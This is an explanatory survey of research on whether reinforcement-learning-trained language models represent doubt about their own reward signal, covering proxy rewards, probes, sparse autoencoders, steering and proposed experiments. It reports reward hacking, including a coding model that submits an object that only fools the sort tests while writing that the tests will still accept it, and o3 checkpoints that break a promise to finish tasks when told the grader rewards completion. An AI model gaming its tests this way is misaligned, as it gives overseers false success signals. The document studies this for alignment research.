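# Internal representations of an agent's confidence in its own reward signal

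## Rewards, learned value and how researchers read a model's activations

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring its behavior and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and whatever assigns it the grader, which may be a set of software tests, a person or another model. Graders make mistakes, and a system can learn to get a high score without doing the task. Researchers now look inside trained networks for computations of how much reward to expect, how surprising an outcome was and, most recently, whether the reward can be trusted.

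In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model to pass software tests and followed its answers to one sorting task during training. At step 20 the model sorted the list with an ordinary library function. By step 40 it instead used an object that satisfied the tests' comparison without sorting anything, and its reasoning treated this as a fair solution. At step 80 it wrote that it was unsure whether this counted. At step 140 it wrote that the program did not solve the problem, then added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

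The mismatch between the work and the score is visible in the text here, but often it isn't. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, note that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them, and that its written reasoning often corresponds poorly to its final action. The remaining option is to check whether the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, indicate that a reward is about to arrive for the wrong reason.

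### Policy, value and prediction error

The policy is the model or agent that chooses actions. OpenAI's introductory guide *Key Concepts in RL* defines it as a rule for deciding what to do. In current systems, this rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. One run through a task is a trajectory or rollout, and the total reward over the run is the return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward if the policy continues to act as usual. Many formulas include a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed.

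These terms carry over to language models with little change. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward is zero at every step but the last, when it is a number from 0 to 1 that measures success. If the grader only passes or fails the answer, the value halfway through is the chance that the finished answer will pass.

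An agent that keeps estimates of value can correct them before the outcome is known. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, from Sutton and Barto's standard RL textbook, defines the correction as the temporal difference (TD) error, also known as the reward prediction error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V(Sₜ) is the estimated value of the current state, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows, and V(Sₜ₊₁) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose a coding agent has an even chance of success at the start and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with no discounting (γ = 1).

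| Step | What happens | Value before | Reward | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent finds the faulty line | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | Its patch breaks another function | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | It submits anyway, and the tests pass | 0.4 | 1 | 0 (task over) | +0.6 |

The three errors add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. The textbook shows that this identity holds whenever the estimates stay fixed during a run. It also notes that each step's error can be computed only one step later, because it depends on what happens next.

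Neither value nor TD error measures the quality of the patch. If the agent had learned that the tests never run the broken function, its value before submitting would have been close to 1 and the last TD error close to 0, even though the patch was just as bad.

### Proxy reward, intended reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training uses, such as the share of tests passed. The intended reward is the score the designers would give if they could judge the work perfectly; some papers call it the gold or ground truth reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even rewards that look objective are proxies. Automatic checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps, and unit tests are incomplete because they check a program's behavior only in chosen cases.

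*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for training on realistic software work. Engineers take a past bug fix from a public code repository, restore the code to its state before the fix and give the agent a description of the problem. When the agent finishes, hidden tests run on the repository. Passing them approximates a correct fix. Designers also choose how to turn the test results into a score. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a solution that meets all 12 checks of the requested behavior still scores zero if it fails one of 100 tests of existing behavior. A designer may well want that rule, but a solution that scores zero under it may still include the requested feature.

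Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward while failing the intended task. To count hacks, researchers need thresholds for both. Beigi and colleagues scored each program on an incomplete set of tests, which served as the proxy, and on a complete set, which stood in for the intended reward. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Programs that passed the proxy tests but scored between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete tests were classed separately as honest but narrow solutions, so a difference between the two scores is not enough to make a program a hack.

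Disagreements also differ in their effect on training. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that a wrong reward has almost no effect if the policy hardly ever produces the output being scored. Some errors even help. For example, a mistakenly low score for a mediocre answer can keep the policy from settling on that answer. An agent that detected every error in its reward would therefore detect many harmless ones.

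A model can also hack its reward without thinking about reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, and whose activations may contain nothing about a grader. They reserve the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may still behave well.

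### The reward changes the weights and seldom enters the input

The everyday picture of RL as an animal getting a treat is misleading for language models under the usual training, and so is the description in OpenAI's guide of an agent that "perceives a reward signal" from its environment. We need to understand why before we can ask whether a model doubts its reward.

Most RL on language models uses policy gradient methods. The model first generates complete answers. A separate program then scores them, and an optimizer changes the weights. For a response y to a prompt x, the basic update is proportional to

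r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make this response more likely, and the reward r only sets how far to move. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the point vivid with training on random rewards, which follows exactly the same procedure. At the first step, a model about to get random rewards and a model about to get accurate ones receive the same prompts, and nothing in their activations could tell the two situations apart.

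A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same task. In the simplified form given in *Ockhamareto* (2026), an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The training recipe in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, applies the same advantage to every token of a response. If one of the two passing programs is a hack and no further check catches it, the optimizer reinforces the hack as much as the legitimate program, along with any reasoning in the hack's response that states the program is wrong.

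The post *Models Don't Get Reward*, on the forum LessWrong, says that a model never "sees" its reward. The model acts, and the next time it runs, its weights are slightly different. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and still common method, trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict value. The critic learns from rewards directly, while the policy still gets only the task as input. One commenter under the post objected that the policy and critic often share weights, so learning to predict reward also changes layers that the policy uses. Another noted that weights changed by past episodes are a kind of memory.

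Both objections are sound, but they narrow the claim without overturning it. A policy may well contain a prediction of its reward, computed from its weights and the current input. It doesn't have access to the reward itself, which normally exists only after the last token. Any doubt about the reward must therefore also be an inference, drawn from the task, the visible code and whatever the model has learned about graders. GRPO also has no critic, and no part of its training objective directly trains the model to predict reward. If a model has such a prediction, it developed because it was useful for something else or because the model had already learned it from earlier training on text.

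There are exceptions, and several of the experiments on this subject rely on them:

- An agent may run tests itself and read the output, which then becomes part of its context. These need not be the tests that decide the reward.
- Some training methods show feedback to a copy of the model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the model answer, put the error messages into the context of the same model and have it re-score each token of the original answer. Training then moves the policy toward the better-informed predictions. The copy has the feedback in its input, but the policy did not have it when it wrote the answer.
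- Rewards can stand in the prompt as text. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play simple choice games in which the prompt recorded the reward for each past move. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, study the same kind of learning within a prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt contains a hint about which numbers earn reward, and the user asks for the opposite kind.
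- A few agents take reward as an ordinary input. The standard example is the Decision Transformer, a network that generates actions from a sequence in which rewards appear alongside observations.

Rewards in a prompt are much easier to study, because the experimenter controls them and knows where in the text they appear. But they need not be connected to the signal that changes the weights, and in the choice games Llama's weights did not change. Findings about how a model handles rewards in its prompt are therefore weak evidence about the reward that trained it.

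### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and its list has 8,192 entries per token. Most of the methods below treat this list as a vector, h, and look for directions in the vector space that correspond to something a person can name.

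A linear probe is a small classifier or regressor that computes a weighted sum of the entries of h. One simple version, which Beigi and colleagues used, takes the average activation over examples that have some property, subtracts the average over examples that lack it, and scores new cases by how far they lie along the resulting direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property, such as the length of the program. Beigi and colleagues took their labels from the model's own written assessments of fixed programs, as scored by two judge models, so their probes track what the model would go on to write about a program, which can differ from the truth.

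A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, trained without labels, that rewrites h as a combination of features, only a few active at a time, and then rebuilds h from them. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity, and the penalty pushes most features to zero. Many of the remaining features correspond to recognizable concepts, but researchers have to identify each one, usually by checking which texts activate it or which known quantity it varies with. With thousands of features to search, some will match a chosen quantity by chance. Failing to find a feature for a quantity is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because SAEs miss some of the information in h.

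A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training favors descriptions that allow a close match, and their NLAs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Researchers using an NLA don't have to decide in advance what to look for, but it can invent details. Given a text on Korean history, one NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighboring tokens. A single sentence from an NLA about a model distrusting its grader is therefore a reason to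 investigate further with other methods.

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations can affect its behavior. The researcher adds the direction v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h′ = h + αv/‖v‖, where α sets the strength. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v points along the first axis, steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). A change in behavior shows that the direction can influence the output, but the model may not ordinarily rely on it, since a strong push can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Good studies compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction.

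Ablation removes the direction instead, so that (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). With an SAE, the researcher sets a chosen feature to zero and passes the rebuilt activation on. If this weakens the behavior and removing an unrelated feature has no effect on it, the model was probably using that information, or something else that shares its direction. A null result is harder to interpret, because a network can hold the same information at another layer or spread it over many tokens.

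AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if three hacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest programs score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are, but their rarity matters a great deal for a monitor. If 1 percent of 10,000 runs are hacks, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest runs will raise 585 alarms, of which 90 are real.

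## What confidence in a reward signal means, and what would count as finding it

To compute an AUROC for a detector of doubt, researchers first have to decide which cases count as positive. Words like "legitimate" and "trustworthy" don't settle this, because people apply them to the grader, to the way an agent earned its score and to the score itself. The definition used here concerns the score. Doubt about the reward is a low estimated probability that the proxy reward in this case agrees with the intended reward. For a grader that only accepts or rejects answers, the strength of the doubt is

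P(R ≠ R* | h)

where R is the proxy reward, R* is the intended reward and h is the history. The history includes everything the agent has to go on: the task, its own answer, any feedback in its context and whatever earlier training left in its weights. For graders that give partial credit, "disagree" has to mean "differ by more than some margin", and the choice of margin is a judgment.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
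|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Scores agree | Scores disagree: good work earns nothing |
| Answer is wrong | Scores disagree: failed work earns reward | Scores agree |

Doubt is the total probability of the two cells where the scores disagree, which contain wrong answers that the grader accepts and correct answers that it rejects. Most research covers only the accepted wrong answers, because reward hacks fall in that cell. For example, Beigi and colleagues trained their probes on a fixed set of programs that includes hacks and honest solutions but treats every program that fails the proxy tests as an ordinary failure, even if it is correct. Such a set can't be used to test whether a model notices when the grader rejects a correct program.

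Doubting a reward can mean suspecting that it is too low, not only too high. If a test contains a typo and fails correct code, a model that knows its code is correct should doubt the zero it gets. A reward can also be wrong when nobody cheated and the test suite is sound. If the suite misses the one input on which a program crashes, the pass is wrong, and a model with reason to suspect the crash should doubt it.

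The definition is harder to apply when a human rater has been flattered. For example, a user might give a model the top score after it praises their business plan. If the designers wanted candid advice and the advice was poor, the score is too high. If the analysis accompanying the praise was excellent, the score agrees with the intended reward, even though flattery may have produced it. By this definition, there is then no reason to doubt the score, although there may be reason to doubt the rater. The definition leaves out how a score came about because researchers can label agreement much more easily than causes. It also assumes that an intended reward exists. If the task is to write a toast that the rater will enjoy, it is unclear whether flattery is an error.

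### Quantities that resemble doubt

A probe trained to find doubt could easily detect something that usually accompanies it instead. Each quantity below can be high while doubt is low, or the reverse.

| Quantity | What it estimates | Case that separates it from doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | How much proxy reward will come | Correct code and a known exploit may both be certain to pass |
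| Prediction error | How far the outcome differed from the expectation | An exploit that works for the hundredth time surprises nobody, but its reward is still wrong |
| Noise in the reward | How much the reward varies by chance | An honest lottery pays out at random, and every payment is correct |
| Doubt about one's own answer | Whether the answer is wrong | A sound grader rejects a wrong answer, so the scores agree |
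| Ignorance of the reward function | What earns reward | A newcomer to a game doesn't know the rules but can trust the scorekeeper |
| Belief that one is being graded | Whether anything will score the output | A student sits an exam with a reliable marker |
| Knowledge that one is breaking a rule | Whether the action is allowed | An agent reads a forbidden file, then fixes the bug properly |

Graders can also make random mistakes. If a grader flips one verdict in ten by chance, a 10 percent doubt about each verdict is correct. But random errors tend to average out over many episodes, and ordinary RL copes with them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reserves the word "corruption" for errors that depend on the situation and do not average out. Its example is a boat-racing agent that scored highly on every lap by circling a lagoon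 and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

Rule-breaking is probably the easiest thing to mistake for doubt about the reward in practice. In most collections of reward hacks, the model both cheats and gets a wrong score, so a probe for guilt-like text and a probe for a false score would do equally well. Telling the two probes apart requires cases where an honest model benefits from a faulty test, and cases where a model breaks a rule but still solves the task.

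### A worked example

Suppose 5 percent of graders are broken and pass everything. The other 95 percent are sound, meaning they pass 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. A model gives its answer a 30 percent chance of being right, submits it and receives a pass.

A sound grader would have passed it with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355. Bayes' rule then gives

P(broken | pass) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.355) ≈ 0.13

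The same calculation for other levels of confidence shows how much depends on the model's opinion of its own work.

| Confidence in the answer | Chance of a pass | After a pass: grader is broken | After a pass: answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 6% | 2% |
| 30% | 39% | 13% | 26% |
| 1% | 15% | 33% | 94% |

All three models have the same information about graders and receive the same result, but they differ in self-assessment. The model that is nearly certain it failed should assign a 33 percent probability to the grader being broken. An overconfident model would trust a broken grader because it expects to pass. If researchers find no sign that a model doubts its grader, they therefore need to check whether the model had detected that its answer was wrong.

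The last column shows doubt about the reward as defined above, which can differ a lot from the probability that the grader is broken. At 1 percent confidence, the pass is almost certainly undeserved, but the most likely explanation is still that a working grader made a mistake. At 90 percent confidence, doubt about the reward is lower than the probability of a broken grader, because a broken grader also gives right answers the right reward. A study should therefore specify whether its probe is meant to track a broken grader or a wrong reward.

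The probability that the grader is broken also depends on earlier results. If the model submits an answer to the same grader on a second task, is again only 1 percent sure that the answer is correct, and passes again, that probability rises from 33 to 82 percent. If the model is instead 30 percent sure each time, two passes raise it only to 29 percent.

In this example, surprise and doubt about the reward both rise as the model's confidence in its answer falls. The pass exceeds the expected reward by 0.61 at 30 percent confidence and by 0.85 at 1 percent, so an experimenter who varied only confidence could mistake a prediction error for doubt. The two differ when the model knows that the grader is broken and will pass any answer. The prediction error is then zero, but a model that is 1 percent sure of its answer should be 99 percent sure that the reward is wrong.

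A language model in ordinary training doesn't see the grader's result before its weights change, so it can only predict whether the grader will be wrong. Before the result, the probability that the grader will pass a wrong answer or fail a right one is 12 percent if the model is 30 percent confident in its answer, and 14 percent if it is 1 percent confident. After a pass, the probability that the grader was wrong is 26 percent in the first case and 94 percent in the second. A probe may therefore find much less in a model that has not seen its score than in an agent that reads its test results.

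### When an agent can know that its reward is wrong

The example gave the model accurate statistics about graders. Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent can learn without them. Their model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of RL, in which an agent moves between states by acting and collects rewards. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

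R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

In one illustration, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 whatever the true reward is. The sensor may be accurate in other states.

The impossibility result compares two worlds that look the same to the agent. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption cancels the change, so the agent observes the same rewards. It therefore behaves identically in both worlds, but behavior that earns a lot of true reward in one earns little in the other. If every reward function and every corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot then has no more reason to distrust the reward it gets in the shower than the reward it gets for baking cakes.

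The problem remains under modest assumptions. Everitt and colleagues also studied a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. The agent knew that at most two states were corrupt, and its environment was easy to move around in. With ten risky states, it could still lose up to 0.9 of a possible 1 per step. Such an agent settles on the state whose observed reward looks most promising, but it can't check whether that particular state is corrupt. So an agent can correctly treat its reward as evidence and still be unable to tell when to doubt it.

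Evidence about a state's reward helps when it comes from outside that state. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In ordinary RL, an agent learns the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. If it can also learn about the shower from a safe state, it can find the true reward. It can also do so by majority vote if it learns about the shower from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. Careful human reviews of past behavior can provide decoupled feedback, as can stories about what people value.

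Language models don't necessarily use such evidence well. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, put the mirror-image problem into a prompt. Exactly one of two options pays a point each round, and a numbered source reports the result. After four rounds the reports reverse, either because the payouts swapped or because the source began to lie. The text of the history is exactly the same in both cases. Nik Khah then added one verified record, which showed the actual result of a single round beside the report. One record is enough to tell which happened, because a source that starts lying in this game never stops.

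The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B identified the lying source every time, but when nothing had changed and the source was honest, it called the source a liar 38 percent of the time. It made no errors on the same histories when the prompt stated the answer. Its accuracy also depended on which round the record checked, and Llama-3.1-70B's answers depended on which letter stood for "honest". The study measured answers, not activations, but a probe trained on a model's own verdicts would learn these biases too.

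Knowledge of the designer is another source of evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. Their robot assumes that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to good behavior in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned there by following the proxy)

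A larger β means a more competent designer. In the Lavaland grid, the designer rewards the robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, so a reward that ignores lava and one that penalizes it would have led to the same behavior there, and the robot has to treat both as possible. On a new map with lava, a robot that takes the proxy reward literally drives through the lava, while one that reasons about the designer combines its uncertainty with cautious planning and goes around.

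In this scheme, the robot's doubt depends on the input. It relies on the proxy for dirt and grass but not for lava, so it is uncertain about where the proxy applies, not about the designer's general reliability. A comparable doubt signal in a coding model would rise on tasks unlike those its graders were built for. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot the proxy function and the training map, while a language model has to infer both.

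### When doubt changes what an agent does

An agent's doubts about its reward function may be correct and still not change what it does. In an ordinary MDP, an uncertain agent acts exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this equivalence holds only if the agent can't learn more about its reward. Otherwise, the uncertainty affects its choices.

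"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person who can switch it off. If the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person knows which case holds and chooses sensibly, because they will switch the robot off in the bad case. The advantage of waiting disappears when the robot is certain of the action's value, and it shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. The paper's example of an unreliable person is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

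If a language model acting as a coding agent can only submit a program, its doubt about the tests may have no visible effect, and an intervention on that doubt would appear to do nothing. The experiment needs to offer an action whose value depends on whether the score is right, such as reporting a faulty test or requesting a second check.

In the related case of a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP), the environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) gives the example of a plant-watering robot whose owners are sometimes away. Overwatering is bad even when no one is there to penalize it, so the robot should not treat the absence of a penalty as approval. In this framework, a problem is solvable if some policy is best under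 every reward function that fits the available observations. A problem is hopeless if every policy is best under at least one such function, as when the agent never sees any reward.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a network to predict unseen rewards from seen ones. This worked well in some environments where a table of observed rewards could not determine the unseen ones, but the network could also wrongly apply what it had learned to plants that needed different treatment. To address this, they train several reward models and improve the policy against those that predict the worst results. Disagreement among the models measures ignorance of the reward function, not doubt about whether the observed rewards are truthful. Mohammedalamen and Bowling assume that every reward the robot sees is truthful, so all the models could agree on a false reward.

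*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies the idea of reward as evidence to natural minds. On this view, the mind uses a reward signal, such as the taste of sugar, to update its estimate of what it is after, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. This is roughly how it uses an image on the retina to estimate distance. A rational agent therefore has no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, because that would create false evidence. It can also discount a reward whose source it knows to be misleading, as people discount an optical illusion.

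This view treats doubt about reward as a normal part of learning, but it is subject to the limit that Everitt and colleagues found. De Font-Reaulx notes that the estimates converge only if the signal is not systematically misleading. For example, if basic value tracks healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, an agent that learns only from the signal won't correct the error. An evidentialist agent also observes and interprets its reward, which a language model in ordinary training cannot do.

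### Does training on a proxy create any pressure to represent legitimacy?

There is a serious argument that researchers looking for doubt should expect to find nothing. It has four premises:

1. Training changes the policy only by way of the proxy reward.
2. A right answer and a wrong answer that the grader accepts earn the same proxy reward.
3. Nothing else in the record of training tells the two apart.
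4. Training strengthens a computation only if it helps to earn reward.

If all four hold, a computation that separates deserved from undeserved reward earns the policy nothing, and training has no reason to build one.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) supplies most of the mathematics. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, grades responses with automatic checkers. The training objective is the probability that the checker accepts a response, p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H is the probability of an incorrect response that the checker accepts. A policy with 60 percent correct responses and 20 percent accepted errors therefore scores the same as one with 20 percent correct responses and 60 percent accepted errors. The first two premises are thus true almost by definition under the usual training.

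A proof supports the premise about the record, but its result is too limited to support the whole argument. Moya and colleagues let a monitor see every prompt, response, verdict and gradient from training. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are errors. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so the records are the same and no monitor can tell the two worlds apart. A correction based on the record alone also cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct responses.

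The result treats every labeling of the accepted responses as possible, including one in which a working sort function is wrong and an object whose equality check always returns true is right. Anyone who can read Python would rule out that labeling at once. Moya and colleagues proved a limit on what verdicts can teach a learner that has no other information about the task, but a pretrained language model has a great deal of other information.

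The last premise is closest to an argument in Turner's 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner writes that reward strengthens the computations that led to an action, and these need not be about reward. If an agent gets a reward for putting away trash in a room with blue walls, we don't expect it to start thinking about how to make walls blue. On this account, we have no better reason to expect it to start thinking about reward, unless it was already doing so when the reward arrived. Turner states that the post did not analyze what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model, so the argument may not apply there.

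One reply to the argument is that a model probably learns the concept of an undeserved score before RL begins, because it has learned to predict internet text full of wrong answer keys, flaky tests, students who game exams and programmers who hard-code expected outputs. RL would then only have to preserve the concept. But having the concept doesn't mean the model applies it to its own current reward. A model might explain why a test is faulty when a user asks, yet compute nothing about the fault while trying to pass that test.

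The other reply is that when what the grader accepts differs from what the task requires, a policy that can predict the grader gets more reward than one that only tries to do the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found behavior consistent with this. They took checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training and fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what the grader rewards. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if they stated that it rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40 and 24 percent.

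The model's sensitivity to beliefs about the grader grew during training, which is strong evidence against the idea that RL leaves a model indifferent to its grader. It does not show that the model represents the grader as mistaken, because a model can do whatever it predicts will be rewarded without representing whether the reward is deserved.

The replies refute the strong conclusion that a trained model will contain no trace of legitimacy. They don't refute the weaker conclusion that proxy training gives no reward for comparing what the grader will accept with what is correct. Proxy training rewards good estimates of what the grader will accept. Where the grader is mostly sound, it also rewards good estimates of what is correct, since correct answers are then the usual way to pass. Moya and colleagues found that training can reduce accepted errors while raising correctness when it uses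 labels from occasional audits, which provide information from outside the grader about whether an accepted response was correct.

If a model's activations contain one direction for "the grader will accept this" and another for "this is correct", a linear probe can compute the difference between them even if the model never compares the two. This is a practical concern because Beigi and colleagues found separate signals for judging correctness and for predicting acceptance.

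### Four tests for a claimed representation of doubt

Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding when an internal state of a language model counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains and use by the model. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. For example, many structures inside a network may be roughly coherent, and accuracy and use help identify the plausible candidates among them. The following tests seem reasonable for doubt about reward.

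1. A probe can decode it on new graders. If researchers fit the probe on faulty unit tests, it should also work on a careless human rater or a wrong answer key. Otherwise it may have learned what a particular exploit looks like in code.
2. It stays separate from its look-alikes. When the experimenter holds expected reward, surprise, confidence in the answer and the rest fixed, the signal should still follow the probability that the score is wrong. A good signal would also move by roughly the right amount, as in the worked example, where the same pass should leave one model with 26 percent doubt and another with 94.
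3. Altering it changes behavior in the right way. Steering toward doubt should make the model check a score, report it or rely on it less. If the model merely becomes hesitant about everything, the direction probably stands for something broader.
4. It is active while the model acts. A question such as "would this grader accept a wrong answer?" may cause the model to work out something that it had not considered before. Researchers therefore need to read the activations during the task, with no such question in the prompt.

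The tests are demanding, and a signal that fails some of them can still be useful. A monitor, for instance, may only need a signal that passes the first. Existing work has probably most neglected the test of whether the signal is active during the task. Beigi and colleagues read their probes at the end of a prompt that asks the model to assess a finished program. This suited their purpose because it kept the program constant across checkpoints, but it shows what the model can work out on request, not whether the signal is active during the task.

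### An experiment that varies only reliability

A small modification to Nik Khah's game can change how reliable the feedback is without changing the size of the reward or how surprising it is. In each trial, the model picks between two new options, which are equally likely to be the one worth a point. A source then reports either 1 point or 0, and its report is correct with probability q. The model can estimate q from verified records of the source's earlier reports.

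Since the chosen option pays half the time, the chance of hearing "1 point" is

0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

for every value of q. The model's confidence in its own choice is also 50 percent throughout. Only the chance that the reported point is real changes.

| Reliability q | Chance of a reported point | Surprise when it comes | Doubt about it | Uncertainty about whether it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
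| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | Moderate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | Greatest |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | None |

The bottom row helps distinguish doubt from general uncertainty. At q = 0 the source always reports the opposite, so the reported point is certainly false and nothing is left uncertain. As q falls to 0, the output of a probe for general uncertainty would peak at q = 0.5 and then fall, while the output of a probe for doubt would keep rising.

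No pair should appear again after its report, so that future payoffs are equal too. The data should also include reports of 0 points. A more reliable source makes it more likely that the model earned a real point after a report of 1, and less likely after a report of 0. The relationship between a probe's output and the source's reliability would therefore reverse between the two reports if the probe tracked expected payoff, but not if it tracked doubt.

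A probe could still use shortcuts, such as relying on the number of mismatched records in the prompt, since unreliable sources come with more of them. As a control, some prompts should contain the same mismatches but attribute them to a source that has no part in the current round. The labels should come from the program that generates the game, not from the model's opinion, given the biases that Nik Khah found. Researchers would record activations at the reported score, and no prompt would ask whether the source is honest.

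For the steering test, the model would choose a second time from the same pair before the pair is retired. After a report of 1, it should stay with its option if q is above 0.5 and switch if q is below. After a report of 0, it should do the reverse. Adding a direction that truly represents doubt about the reward signal should therefore turn staying into switching after a 1, and switching into staying after a 0. General caution or a lower expectation of the payoff would not produce both changes.

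The same arithmetic applies to coding problems that a model solves half the time. One test suite passes 90 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of incorrect ones, while another passes 60 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of incorrect ones. Each suite passes half of all programs, so a pass is equally surprising from either. But a program that passes the first suite has a 90 percent chance of being correct, compared with 60 percent for the second. If a direction found in the point game represents doubt about reward in general, it should also separate the two suites.

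All of this concerns feedback that the model reads in its prompt. To study the reward that changes the weights, researchers could train a model with both suites, label each task with the suite that will grade it, and read the activations before the task is scored. Moya and colleagues' result implies that the verdicts alone could not teach the model which suite is better. If the activations still identified the worse suite, the model must have learned this by reading the tests or by judging its own programs.

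## Expected reward and reward prediction error inside models

Expected reward and prediction error are the best-studied quantities that could be mistaken for doubt about the reward. In some agents, the network outputs an estimate of value, so researchers don't have to search for them.

### Value in reinforcement learning agents

An actor-critic agent, such as one trained with PPO, has a policy (the actor) and a critic that estimates value. Training adjusts the critic to shrink its TD errors and moves the actor toward actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. Because the critic outputs its value estimates directly, researchers can record them at every step of a game and compute the TD errors without a probe.

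In Everitt and colleagues' boat race, a well-trained critic would give a high value to circling the lagoon, and that value would correctly predict the score.

Policies without a critic are harder to read, though there is some theoretical reason to expect information about value in them. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from an idealized policy that balances reward against randomness:

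log π*(a | s) = (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / τ

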